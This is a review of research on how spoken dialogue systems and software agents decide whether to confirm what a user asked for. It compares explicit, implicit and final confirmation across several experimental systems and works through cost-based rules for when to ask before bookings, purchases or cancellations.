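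In a test with 16 people and 2,007 utterances, users failed to correct 82% of wrong implicit confirmations and failed to confirm 33% of correct explicit ones. Not responding left wrong values in place after implicit confirmation but removed right ones after explicit confirmation.

Skantze suggests that intonation may explain both figures. Higgins used short fragments without a detailed model of how to pronounce them, and few people had met such fragments in a dialogue system before, so users often did not recognise their purpose. In print, a question mark shows that "Red?" is a question, but a synthetic voice has to show this through pitch and timing.

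Experiments with synthetic speech make this explanation plausible. In *The effects of prosodic features on the interpretation of clarification ellipses*, Edlund, House and Skantze (2005) played listeners short Swedish exchanges in which a computer repeated part of what the user had said. They varied the intonation of the repeated fragment and asked what the computer meant. An early, low pitch peak made the fragment sound like acceptance, while a late, high peak made it sound like a request for clarification. In *User responses to prosodic variation in fragmentary grounding utterances in dialog*, Skantze, House and Edlund (2006) then used a colour-naming task to test whether intonation also changes how people reply.

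The task may account for some of the uncorrected errors in Higgins. Skantze points out that a misrecognised description can still be true, since a user who never mentioned a red building may still be able to see one. Such a user has little reason to object. The 82% figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a system confirmed the wrong ticket destination.

### Why systems misrecognised corrections

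Hirschberg and colleagues report that TOOT misrecognized corrections more often than other turns. It got at least one word wrong in 61% of corrections, compared with 33% of other turns, and lost or changed information the task required in 53%, compared with 21%.

Over-careful pronunciation explained only part of this difference. Another likely cause was that TOOT had no grammars, or lists of permitted word sequences, for corrections. Litman and colleagues explain that its designers wrote grammars only for the answers they expected to each question. If TOOT asked for a city and the caller named one but also corrected the time, the reply fell outside the grammar. Litman and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

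This limitation causes particular trouble for implicit confirmation. After "To Rotterdam. What time do you want to leave?", a recogniser set up only for times may be unable to process "No, Amsterdam". With an explicit question about the city, the designer can at least expect a "no" or another city.

TOOT's accuracy in recognising corrections also varied with how callers worded them. It got at least one word wrong in 45% of straight repetitions and 52% of corrections that left something out, but in 72% of paraphrases and 90% of corrections that added information. Corrections that added information were longer, slower and higher in pitch than ordinary turns. Callers repeated themselves more often when TOOT asked all the questions and confirmed each answer explicitly. The repetition may have made their corrections easier to recognise, although the versions of TOOT also differed in how freely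 callers could speak.

When callers made several corrections in a row, their speech kept changing. Later corrections were higher in pitch, longer and slower, but softer, and they followed longer pauses. Listeners did not judge them more over-careful than earlier ones.

### Detecting a correction

The simplest way to detect a correction is to listen for "no". In TOOT, a lone "no" made up only 23% of the turns in which callers first showed awareness of an error, and 43% of all lone "no" turns served another purpose, such as answering a question.

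In RoomLine, callers answered "no" to 72% of wrong explicit confirmations, but the recogniser's output contained "no" in only 61% of cases. The recogniser sometimes produced "small" instead, which sounds similar and was a sensible answer elsewhere in the conversation.

Researchers therefore trained programs to combine several kinds of evidence. Krahmer and colleagues' program classified each of their 487 confirmations and replies by comparing it with the most similar of the others. In 97% of cases, the program correctly decided whether there was a problem, while always guessing that there was none would have been right in 68%. The program was right in 96% of cases when it used only two features, whether the caller said "yes" and how many details they corrected.

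They describe this as an upper limit, because people had coded the features by hand. They also counted a wrong value as unproblematic if the caller explicitly accepted it. In later work they cite, van den Bosch, Krahmer and Swerts achieved 90% accuracy with information a working system would have, namely the types of the last six system questions and the recogniser's candidate words for the last two replies.

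Litman and colleagues tried to identify which of 2,328 turns from TOOT were corrections, using only automatically available information. Their best program misclassified 15.7% of turns, compared with 29.0% for always guessing that a turn was not a correction and 25.7% for treating every turn after a rejection as a correction. The program found 71% of the corrections, and 75% of the turns it flagged were corrections.

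The recogniser's output alone, including its confidence scores, gave an error rate of 16.4%, and pitch, loudness and timing alone gave 19.7%. Litman and colleagues think the sound of a correction is more likely than its words to carry over to other systems, because train-travel vocabulary would be of little use elsewhere.

### Updating the confidence score after the reply

Detecting corrections can't help when callers don't correct an error, but a system can still revise its confidence in the value it confirmed. Bohus calls this belief updating.

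RoomLine first used simple rules to update its confidence in a value after a confirmation. If it recognised a "yes" after an explicit confirmation, it raised the confidence score to 0.95, and if it recognised a "no", it deleted the value. After an implicit confirmation, a new value replaced the old one, and a "no" usually counted against the old one. Any other reply raised the score to 0.95, so the system treated a value as almost certain whenever it detected no objection, even though callers left half of the wrong values uncorrected.

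Bohus replaced the rules with statistical models trained on the recorded calls. The simplest used logistic regression to estimate whether the confirmed value was right. With three less common terms left out, its equation for explicit confirmations is:

ln(P(wrong) ÷ P(right)) = 4.33 − 4.83 × R + A + V

R is how often the recogniser was right when it output this value in the training calls. A depends on the reply: it is −5.04 for a "yes", 2.87 for a "no" and −1.00 for anything else. V is 2.87 if the reply contains a different value and zero otherwise. One of the terms left out here is for replies that the recogniser output as the single word "small", which the model learned almost certainly meant "no".

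The equation for implicit confirmations has different weights and also includes the initial confidence score and the number of turns so far. The table shows the results of both equations for a value that the recogniser gets right 80% of the time. The implicit results use an initial score of 0.65 and the fifth turn of the call.

| Recognised reply | Value is right, after explicit confirmation | Value is right, after implicit confirmation |
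|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with no new value | 99% | 98% |
| Neither "yes" nor "no", with no new value | 63% | 89% |
| "No", with no new value | 3% | 62% |
| Neither "yes" nor "no", but a new value | 9% | 23% |

If a caller says "no" after an explicit confirmation, the value is almost certainly wrong. A "no" after an implicit confirmation is weaker evidence, because the caller may be answering the system's next question. A reply with neither "yes" nor "no" suggests an error more strongly after an explicit confirmation, because the caller has not answered a direct question.

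Bohus's larger models also tracked competing values. In his illustration, a system asks a caller, "Did you say Boston?", and the recogniser's guesses at the reply include "no", "Austin" and "Aspen". The probability of Boston falls from 0.23 to 0.10, while Aspen gets 0.42 and Austin 0.23. The system then confirms Aspen implicitly and asks for the destination. The caller names San Francisco without objecting to Aspen, and Aspen's probability rises to 0.68. The old rules would have raised its score to 0.95.

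Bohus tested the simplest model on calls he had held out from training. He compared it with RoomLine's rules and with a similar rule applied to perfect transcripts of the callers' replies.

| How the system judged the value after the reply | Wrong after explicit | Wrong after implicit | Wrong after unplanned implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoomLine's rules, using the recogniser's output | 16.5% | 26.1% | 14.9% |
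| Similar rule, using perfect transcripts | 4.1% | 18.3% | 12.4% |
| Trained model, using the recogniser's output | 4.4% | 14.0% | 9.4% |

After explicit confirmations, the model did about as well as a simple rule that was given perfect speech recognition. After implicit confirmations, it did better than that rule. Callers did not always object to a wrong value, and perfect recognition could not help the rule when they didn't, whereas the model could also take into account which values the recogniser often got wrong.

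Bohus then tested whether better estimates led to more successful calls. He randomly assigned 40 people to RoomLine with the old rules or to a version with trained models, and gave each up to ten booking scenarios. He recruited only non-native speakers of English because he expected the models to help most when recognition was poor. He excluded one participant who misunderstood most of the scenarios.

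Participants completed 81.3% of tasks with the models and 73.7% with the rules. Chance could plausibly explain this difference (p = 0.07), but much of the variation between calls came from how well the system recognised each speaker. Once Bohus adjusted for this, the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.01). When the recogniser got 30% of words wrong, the models raised the predicted success rate from 64% to 78%. With the rules, the system would have needed a word error rate of 16% to do as well. Successful calls also took about 10% fewer turns with the models at the same error rate.

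Better interpretation of replies to confirmations probably accounts for only part of this gain. The new version also updated its beliefs after ordinary questions, and when it recognised a value that it had neither asked for nor confirmed. In the recorded calls, the old rules were wrong 45% of the time in this last case, and the trained model 15%. The experiment did not test these changes separately.

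## Which confirmation style did better when they were compared?

In 1993, callers to an experimental Italian train timetable line got the information they wanted more often with explicit confirmation than with implicit confirmation, but the calls with explicit confirmation took nearly twice as many turns. Later experiments added final confirmation, let callers change the confirmation strategy, or had the system learn when to confirm.

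### Two versions of a timetable line

*Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (Danieli and Gerbino, 1995) describes two trials of the Italian line, which the Turin laboratory CSELT had built. The explicit version asked "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" and, after a "no", checked each city separately. The implicit version went straight on to questions such as "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?"

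Twenty people who had never used a computerised telephone service took part in the first trial, and 15 CSELT staff took part in the second. Everyone called both versions, which used the same speech recogniser, and followed scenarios that specified the cities.

| | First trial, explicit | First trial, implicit | Second trial, explicit | Second trial, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word accuracy (both versions together) | 52% | 52% | 60% | 60% |
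| Successful calls | 78% | 51% | 97% | 83% |
| Average number of turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average length (minutes) | 5:15 | 3:20 | 5:09 | 2:59 |
| Share of turns spent on errors | 10% | 27% | 9.5% | 15% |

A larger share of the implicit version's turns were error turns, but its calls were much shorter. In the first trial, it had only about three error turns per call, compared with two for the explicit version. In the second trial, both versions had about two.

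Danieli and Gerbino attribute much of the explicit version's advantage to its narrow questions, whose answers were easier to predict than replies to an implicit confirmation. Predictability mattered because the recogniser got nearly half of all words wrong.

The two versions also differed in other ways. When the explicit version had trouble, it could ask callers to say single words or spell a name, and continue the call. The implicit version told callers to contact a human operator after three failed requests to repeat, so some of its calls were short because they ended this way. The explicit version also answered questions about fares and on-board services, which lengthened its calls. The trials therefore compare two whole systems, and the confirmation style accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

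Implicit confirmation showed the same weakness in a second railway project. Lavelle, de Calmés and Pérennou (1999), in *Confirmation strategies to improve correction rates in a telephonic inquiry dialogue system*, compared three strategies in DEMON, a train-information line built for the European project ARISE, and judged them by what happened when a confirmation was wrong. The first strategy used implicit questions as widely as possible, and callers seldom refuted them when they were wrong, much as RoomLine's callers let about half of its wrong implicit confirmations pass. The researchers also tried reordering the details within the implicit questions.

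### Confirming once, at the end

A system can also save turns by leaving all its checks to a final confirmation. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, compared the usability of explicit, implicit and final confirmation in one speech system, CAMMIA. Users preferred final confirmation, which took fewer turns, when the dialogue contained no errors, and explicit confirmation when an error occurred.

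A call to TOOT, AT&T's experimental line for train times, suggests why an error might reverse the preference. Even in the setting its designers called "no confirmation", TOOT read back the whole request before searching the railway's website, because the search was resource-intensive. This setting therefore had a final confirmation but no earlier ones. A caller who wanted to go to New York heard TOOT offer to find trains to Washington, DC, and said "no". TOOT went back to "How may I help you?" and misheard the caller's next two attempts to state the request. The final confirmation had caught the mistake, but the same recogniser still had to get every detail right. An explicit question about the destination would have exposed the error while only one detail was in doubt.

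On a screen, confirmation can be much easier to use when it comes after the system has interpreted the whole command. McGee, Cohen and Oviatt (1998), in *Confirmation in Multimodal Systems*, asked eight people to plan flood and fire rescues by speaking and drawing on a map. In one mode, the system asked them to confirm the words it had recognised before it combined those words with the drawing. In the other, it first worked out the complete command and showed the result, such as a new checkpoint, on the map. Users could approve or erase the result with a button, or approve it by giving their next command.

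Late confirmation cut the error rate from 20% to 14% and the average time per scenario from 13.5 to 10.7 minutes. It helped that the system could use the drawing to rule out some misheard words before asking anything, and that users could confirm without a separate action. McGee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rudnicky in which people entered more digits by voice with implicit confirmation than with explicit confirmation. Both tasks involved many small inputs, so an extra step for each one would have added up quickly.

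Earlier users of the map system assumed that a command would run once they confirmed it. They thought the system was asking for permission to act, but it was only checking that it had understood their words. The command could still fail when the system combined those words with the drawing.

### Changing strategy during a call

TOOT could confirm explicitly, implicitly or only at the end. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan (1999) tested whether callers would do better if they could choose. They recruited 20 AT&T summer employees who were new to such systems, and each made four calls. Half started with directed questions ("Which city do you want to go to?") and explicit confirmation, and the other half with open questions and confirmation only at the end. Within each half, five people could say "change strategy" at any time and five could not.

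Callers found the right train in 80% of calls when they could change the strategy and in 55% when they could not. Those who started with open questions changed it in 11 of 20 calls, compared with 6 of 20 for those who started with directed questions, and they benefited more from the option. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their willingness to use TOOT again at 3.8, compared with 1.7 for callers who had to keep the open questions. Among callers who started with directed questions, the ratings were 3.6 with the option and 3.5 without it.

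The fixed versions of TOOT also differed in how accurately they recognized callers' speech. The average recognition score was 88% with directed questions and explicit confirmation, but 58% with open questions and only the final check. Directed questions keep answers short and within the system's vocabulary, so recognition accuracy depended partly on the strategy. A designer who measures accuracy under one strategy can't assume it will hold under another.

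In *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan (2000) then made TOOT change strategy automatically. It started every call with open questions, and the final check was the only confirmation. After four utterances, it began moving to a more cautious setting whenever more than 3% of the utterances since the last change had low confidence scores. In a call of ordinary length, one low-scoring utterance was enough. The first move introduced implicit confirmation ("I heard you say…"), the second introduced directed questions with explicit confirmation, and TOOT never returned to a less cautious setting.

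Six novices used this version for four calls each, and six others used a version that kept its initial setting. Litman and Pan scored each call 1 if the caller wrote down both the right departure time and the right travel time, and 0.5 if only one was right. Calls averaged 0.65 with this version and 0.23 with the other. They were also shorter with this version, averaging 13.7 system turns instead of 17.4, though with 12 people this difference in length could easily be chance.

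The adaptive version became more cautious in 19 of its 24 calls, so its open start was wrong for most of these novices. A system that was cautious throughout might have done just as well. In the earlier experiment, callers restricted to directed questions and explicit confirmation were as successful and as satisfied as those who started with open questions and could change them. Litman and Pan suspect that experienced callers would have benefited less from the cautious version.

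Every automatic change in TOOT altered both the kind of question and the kind of confirmation, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.65 can't be credited to confirmation alone.

### Learning when to confirm

NJFun, another AT&T telephone system, helped people find things to do in New Jersey and learned its strategy from calls. It needed to know the activity, the place and the time of day. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, let it choose between explicit confirmation and none, but did not include implicit confirmation as an option.

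NJFun represented the state of a call with a few features, including which detail it was working on, whether its confidence in that detail was low, medium or high, and whether an earlier detail had caused trouble. In 42 of the resulting states, it could choose between two sensible actions, such as confirming a detail or moving on, or asking an open question or a more directed one. For training, it chose between them at random in 311 calls by 54 AT&T employees. A call scored 1 if NJFun searched its database with all three details right, and −1 otherwise.

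From these calls, Singh and colleagues estimated the value Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the action's immediate reward, which is zero until the end of the call. P is the fraction of times the action led to the next state s′, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available in s′. The sum covers all possible next states. The learned policy takes the highest-valued action in each state.

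NJFun mostly confirmed details with lower confidence scores, but the confidence level at which it stopped confirming depended on the detail, the type of question and how the call had gone. In one example, a caller asks about winetasting in Lambertville in the morning. All three details have high confidence scores, but NJFun confirms only the town and the time, which it could not do with a single confidence threshold.

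When 21 new people made 124 calls with the learned policy, NJFun got all three details right in 64% of calls, compared with 52% in training. The improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Scores that gave credit for partly completed requests improved more clearly (p = 0.029), while callers' ratings of the system barely changed.

The gain came on the last four of each caller's six tasks, where completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two, completion fell from 66% to 55%, although that fall could be chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited practised callers because most of the training calls came from people who had already tried the system.

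NJFun made its choices at random during training, so some calls happened to follow a simple fixed policy throughout. Singh and colleagues used those calls to estimate how well each policy would have done, and also calculated each policy's value from their model. The table converts their average rewards into completion rates.

| Policy | Matching training calls | Completed in those calls | Completion predicted by the model |
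|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, always confirm | 11 | 64% | 66% |
| Open questions, never confirm | 15 | 40% | 53% |
| Directed questions, always confirm | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Directed questions, never confirm | 11 | 46% | 54% |
| Learned policy | 12 | 83% | 77% |

Unlike the TOOT experiments, these estimates separate the effect of confirmation from the effect of question type. Confirming seems to have helped after open questions, where callers could say almost anything, but not after directed ones. The evidence is weak because each policy had only 5 to 15 calls. The forecast for the learned policy was also too high, at 77% of calls completed, when new callers completed 64%.

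### Formal and conversational wording

Callers may judge a confirmation by how it sounds as well as by whether it prevents mistakes. In *Towards Personalization of Spoken Dialogue System Communication Strategies*, Gordon, Georgila and colleagues (2021) had 18 people type requests to a simulated home assistant operated by a hidden person. The assistant was formal or conversational, made occasional deliberate errors or none, and gave replies the researchers classed as explicit ("I stopped the washer") or implicit ("You got it. I handled that").

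The "explicit" replies stated what the assistant had done or was doing, while the "implicit" ones only acknowledged the request, without showing what the assistant had understood. Neither kind asked the user to approve the action, so the study is about how much a system should say when it carries out a request, and it can't settle whether the system should wait for permission.

Participants had no overall preference between the fuller replies and the acknowledgements. With formal wording, however, they rated the quality of the fuller replies higher, at an average of 5.69 out of 7 compared with 4.90 for the acknowledgements. With conversational wording, they rated the acknowledgements slightly higher, at 5.23 compared with 5.04, but this difference could be due to chance.

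Oddly, participants preferred assistants that made errors, and gave their highest quality ratings (6.17) to those that made errors and stated what they were doing. Gordon and colleagues suggest that people liked the quick recovery and thought an occasional misunderstanding made the assistant seem human. Errors were unusually harmless in this set-up, because participants could see on screen whether the washing machine was running, the operator fixed each error at the next turn, and nobody could go on to a new task until the current one was right. People would probably mind an error more if they discovered it a week later on a bank statement.

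### Recognition accuracy and the price of a failure

Better recognition should favour lighter confirmation, because there are fewer errors to catch. As expected, the explicit version's lead in successful calls fell from 27 percentage points in the first Italian trial, where the recogniser got 52% of words right, to 13 points in the second, where it got 60% right. But the second trial also replaced the novices with laboratory staff, who may have been better at talking to the machine. CAMMIA's users changed their preference when an error occurred, and NJFun learned to confirm mainly when its confidence was lower.

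None of these experiments varied recognition accuracy alone, so they support the direction of the effect but don't show the accuracy at which one style overtakes another. That point would also depend on how serious a failure is. In the first Italian trial, calls with the explicit version took nearly two minutes longer on average, or about 7 extra minutes of calling for each additional success. In the second trial, the figure was about 16 minutes. Someone who only wants a train time might rather risk a failed call and ring again, but someone buying a non-refundable ticket might accept 16 extra minutes to avoid booking the wrong city.

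The participants looked up trains, picked imaginary outings and operated a pretend washing machine, so a mistake wasted at most some of their time. People spending their own money might listen to a confirmation more carefully. But the participants also had scenarios that told them what to ask for, which makes a wrong city easier to spot than it is for a customer who only half remembers their plans. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

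They also had few participants, and callers differed a good deal. Only two users of the adaptive version of TOOT completed all four tasks. For one, the system became more cautious twice in every call, while for the other it changed once or not at all. With six people in each group, one or two unusually clear speakers could noticeably shift the averages.

Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of voice applications, recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and an error would do little harm. It recommends explicit confirmation when confidence is low, before an action that the application can't undo, and where business rules require it, for example before a payment. The experiments give some support to the advice about confidence. The advice about payments and irreversible actions is based on how much harm a mistake would do, which none of the experiments varied.

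## How can a system work out whether to confirm?

Telephone systems commonly used fixed confidence thresholds to choose between accepting, confirming and rejecting. These thresholds reflect how likely the system is to be wrong, but not how serious a mistake would be. Later methods weigh the probability of a mistake, its severity and the burden of asking, and the same calculation works for payments, bookings and cancellations.

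### What fixed thresholds leave out

Paek and Horvitz's *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog* compares two questions that a spoken system might ask a computer user: whether to show the next email message, and whether to do a clean install of the operating system. If the system wrongly recognises a "yes", the user has to close a message in the first case but may lose everything on the disk in the second. A system with one confidence threshold requires the same confidence in both answers before acting.

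Many systems also asked again if confidence was below a threshold n, unless they had already asked more than m times. Paek and Horvitz object that designers had no clear way to choose n or m. Skantze adds that designers usually relied on intuition.

Tuning a threshold carefully isn't enough if the stakes vary from one request to the next. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on software that offers unrequested help, finds that a fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be the best policy only under narrow conditions. The benefit of acting has to rise with the probability that the user wants help, and the other features of the action have to stay the same or be properly averaged out.

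### The expected-utility rule

Paek and Horvitz propose choosing the response with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user:

best action = the action a with the largest value of Σ P(h) × u(a, h)

Here h is a possible state of the world, such as "the user said yes", P(h) is its probability, and u(a, h) is the utility of taking action a in that state. The sum covers all possible states.

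In an invented example of how the rule treats the two questions differently, the system is 90% sure that the user said "yes", and asking again does 0.5 units of harm by annoying the user. Wrongly opening an email does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm of going ahead is 0.1, which is less than 0.5, and the system should open it. If the action is wiping the disk, a mistake does 1,000 units of harm, which raises the expected harm to 100, so the system should ask.

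Microsoft's DeepListener, a research system for spoken commands, applied this rule to more than two states. The user might be giving a command, might need more time, or might be talking to someone else. The system could ask the user to confirm the most likely command, choose between the two most likely, repeat the command, or rephrase it. It also carried its probabilities over from one turn to the next, so if it recognized the same command twice with the same moderate confidence, it could become more certain, whereas a system with a fixed threshold might ask a third time.

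People set DeepListener's utilities with on-screen sliders. They could also draw a curve to show how their annoyance grew with each repeated question. In Paek and Horvitz's example, the first three questions bother the user little, but frustration then rises sharply.

The reasoning also applies when a system has to guess whether someone wants help at all. LookOut, which Horvitz describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. If asking is not an option, the system should act when the probability is above

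p* = H ÷ (H + B)

H is the harm of acting when the user does not want it, and B is the benefit of acting when the user does, both compared with doing nothing. If an unwanted appointment window is four times as bad as a wanted one is good, then p*, the probability above which acting is better than doing nothing, is 0.8. Asking is usually less harmful than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so it is the best choice for probabilities in the middle. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

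Both can change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that help matters more to someone in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the thresholds. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still making an unstated assumption about the utilities.

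A system can also make several kinds of error, some worse than others. *CATWAY* (2026) calculates thresholds for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. With one set of penalties for these errors, the robot should ask once there is about a 17% chance that an otherwise clear instruction is ambiguous, or a 5% chance that it is unsafe.

### Skantze's four cost functions

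DeepListener's utilities came from people's judgements. Skantze instead estimated costs from recorded conversations with Higgins, the pedestrian guide. He measured cost as the total number of syllables spoken by the user and the system, because that total was the best predictor of user satisfaction.

Each response has an expected cost that depends on p, the probability that the system's interpretation is right:

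| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | (1 − p) × M |
| Implicit confirmation | p × I₁ + (1 − p) × (I₂ + f × M) |
| Explicit confirmation | p × (E₁ + g × R) + (1 − p) × E₂ |
| Rejection | p × R |

- M is the number of extra syllables that a misunderstanding adds to the conversation.
- R is the number of syllables needed to replace a correct detail that the system has thrown away.
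- I₁ and I₂ are the lengths of an implicit confirmation and the user's response to it when the interpretation is right and when it is wrong. E₁ and E₂ are the same for explicit confirmation.
- f is the share of wrong implicit confirmations that users fail to correct, which was 82% in Higgins.
- g is the share of correct explicit confirmations that users fail to confirm, which was 33%.

The two failure rates appear in different places because a user who ignores an implicit confirmation can leave a wrong detail in place, with the full loss M, while ignoring an explicit one can discard a correct detail, with loss R.

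Skantze applies this to a user who says "I want to go to an ATM". If the system has misunderstood, it guides the user towards the wrong place, and the conversation takes an average of 261.6 more syllables before the user arrives there or restates the goal. Replacing a rejected goal takes 15.0 syllables. The confirming phrase has 3 syllables, and with the average response added, I₁ is 3.1, I₂ is 4.2, E₁ is 4.4 and E₂ is 5.1. Putting these numbers into the cost functions gives:

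| Response | Expected cost in syllables | p = 0.30 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | 261.6 × (1 − p) | 183.1 | 26.2 | **5.2** |
| Implicit confirmation | 3.1 × p + 218.7 × (1 − p) | 154.0 | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| Explicit confirmation | 9.35 × p + 5.1 × (1 − p) | 6.4 | **8.9** | 9.3 |
| Rejection | 15 × p | **4.5** | 13.5 | 14.7 |

The lowest cost in each column is in bold. Rejection and explicit confirmation cost the same when 15p = 9.35p + 5.1(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.47. Explicit confirmation and silent acceptance cost the same when p ≈ 0.965. The system should therefore reject the goal below 0.47, confirm it explicitly between 0.47 and 0.965, and accept it silently above 0.965.

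Implicit confirmation never has the lowest expected loss. It does better than explicit confirmation only when p is above about 0.97, and at that level silent acceptance does better still. When 82% of errors go uncorrected, an implicit confirmation removes little of the risk and still takes time.

That result depends heavily on the 82% figure, which is probably too high for a destination, because users have more reason to object to a wrong destination than to a wrong description of a building.

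The thresholds change if users leave only 20% of wrong implicit confirmations uncorrected. This calculation is not from Skantze's paper. With every other number unchanged, the cost of implicit confirmation becomes 3.1p + 56.5(1 − p), and it is the best response when p is between about 0.89 and 0.985. Explicit confirmation is best between 0.47 and 0.89.

By the same method, implicit confirmation is worthwhile at some confidence levels only if users leave fewer than about 66% of errors uncorrected. RoomLine's callers left 52% uncorrected in their next turn, and at that rate implicit confirmation is best only when confidence is between about 0.956 and 0.975. A designer who wants to use implicit confirmation for something important therefore needs good evidence that users will object to errors.

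### Different details need different thresholds

When users described their surroundings, Skantze valued each detail by how many possible locations it ruled out. The average detail ruled out about a third of them. "I can see a mailbox" ruled out 78%, which made it worth 3.7 average details, so replacing it would take about 56 syllables. "I can see a two storey building" ruled out only 12%, so replacing it would take fewer than 5 syllables. A misunderstanding about the mailbox was also more likely to rule out the user's true location and force the system to start again.

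Skantze presents the results as graphs. The thresholds below come from putting his figures into the cost functions.

| What the user says | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a two storey building" | Below 0.71 | Never | Never | Above 0.71 |
| "a mailbox" | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| "an ATM" | Below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.965 | Never | Above 0.965 |

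If the system is 80% sure in each case, it should accept the two-storey building without confirmation, confirm the mailbox implicitly and confirm the ATM explicitly. No single set of confidence thresholds would produce all three decisions.

An important detail doesn't always need a high threshold for rejection. The mailbox is hard to replace, so the system should ask about it even when the interpretation is probably wrong.

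Skantze had not tested these thresholds in a working system. He collected the data while Higgins was using hand-set thresholds. New thresholds would change how conversations went, and therefore the costs, so he suggests re-estimating the costs after each change. The model also includes no cost for rejecting a wrong interpretation, although Bohus and Rudnicky found that correct rejections reduced efficiency in the Communicator.

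It also handles only one detail at a time. Suppose the system hears "a red building to the left" and is 80% sure of "red" but only 20% sure of "left". With two details there are four possible states and 16 combinations of responses, so a designer has to estimate 64 costs instead of 8.

### The same decision in money

Syllables measure the length of a conversation, but the main cost of buying the wrong ticket is its price, so it makes more sense to count everything in money for purchases and bookings.

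Let p be the probability that the action is what the user wants, L the loss if it isn't, c the cost of the user's time in answering a question, and d the catch rate. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks first, the expected loss is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L, because the user still misses some errors. Asking is cheaper when

p < 1 − c ÷ (d × L)

The inputs in the following examples are illustrative. A question takes ten seconds to read and answer, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, so c is about $0.056. The user catches half of all errors, so d is 0.5.

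| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a non-refundable ticket | $400 | 0.9997 |
| Cancelling a hotel room that would cost more to rebook | $80 | 0.9986 |
| Booking a restaurant table | $2 | 0.94 |

The $2 loss for the restaurant is the value of about six minutes of the user's time, spent canceling the table and booking another. For the ticket, the agent should ask unless it expects fewer than about 3 mistakes in 10,000 purchases. Such a low error rate is hard to establish, because a tester would need to see about 10,800 purchases in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident of it, and a language model's own estimate of p may be unreliable. In practice, the agent should therefore ask before every expensive purchase that it can't reverse.

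Under the formula, with the same c and d, an agent with a fixed threshold that asks whenever p is below 0.9 is treating every mistake as a loss of about $1.11. That might be reasonable for a restaurant table, but not for a plane ticket.

Asking is less worthwhile when users catch few errors. If they caught only one error in ten, the threshold for the restaurant table would fall from 0.94 to 0.72. The threshold for the ticket would still be 0.9986, but asking would prevent much less of the expected loss. If there is a 1% chance that the ticket is wrong, buying it without asking has an expected loss of $4.00. Asking reduces this to $2.06 if the user catches half of errors, but only to $3.66 if the user catches a tenth. An agent that asks a question people barely read follows the rule but leaves most of the risk in place, so making the question clearer may help more than asking more often.

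Small doubts about the details of a booking also add up. If an agent is 98% sure of each detail (the restaurant, date, time, number of guests and name), its confidence in each is above the 0.94 threshold. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about 90%, so the agent should ask for a final confirmation of the whole booking.

Asking before a cancellation can lose the user money as well as ten seconds. Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a hotel room before free cancellation ends at midnight, after which the hotel charges $150. If the agent asks for confirmation, there is a 1% chance that the user won't see the question in time. This raises the expected cost of asking by up to $1.50 and lowers the confidence threshold from 0.9986 to about 0.96. An agent that is 98% sure should now cancel without waiting for an answer, although a wrong cancellation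 would still cost $80.

The formula assumes that users never say "no" to an action they want and that correcting an error takes no time or effort once the user has caught it. It also covers only the risk that the agent does the wrong thing, but a company may have to ask for approval of a payment however sure it is of the details.

### Acting with notice and an undo period

If the user can reverse an action, the agent can also go ahead, tell the user what it has done, and allow some time to undo it. Alternatively, it can announce the action and wait briefly before carrying it out, as some email programs do when a user presses "send".

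Suppose the hotel in the last example will reinstate a room for free within an hour of its cancellation. Reading a notice takes the user three seconds, worth about 1.7 cents, and reinstating the room takes three minutes, worth $1. The agent is 98% sure that the user wants to cancel, and there is no midnight deadline.

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cancels without saying so | 0.02 × $80 = $1.60 |
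| Asks first, and the user catches half of errors | $0.056 + 0.02 × 0.5 × $80 = $0.86 |
| Cancels with notice, and the user undoes half of errors in time | $0.017 + 0.02 × (0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $80) = $0.83 |

With these numbers, asking and giving notice cost almost the same. The comparison depends on whether people notice errors equally well in both cases, which is doubtful. A notice with an undo period works like an implicit confirmation, because the agent treats silence as approval. With RoomLine's catch rates of 90% for explicit and 48% for implicit confirmation, asking would cost $0.22 and giving notice $0.86.

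Cancelling with notice has a clearer advantage over asking first when delay is expensive. With the midnight deadline, and if users catch half of errors either way, asking would cost about $2.32, while cancelling with notice would still cost $0.83.

All this assumes that undoing the action restores what the user had. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for exact restoration. It is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A message that someone has read fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it. A ticket refund usually fails the second, because the seller has to agree to it.

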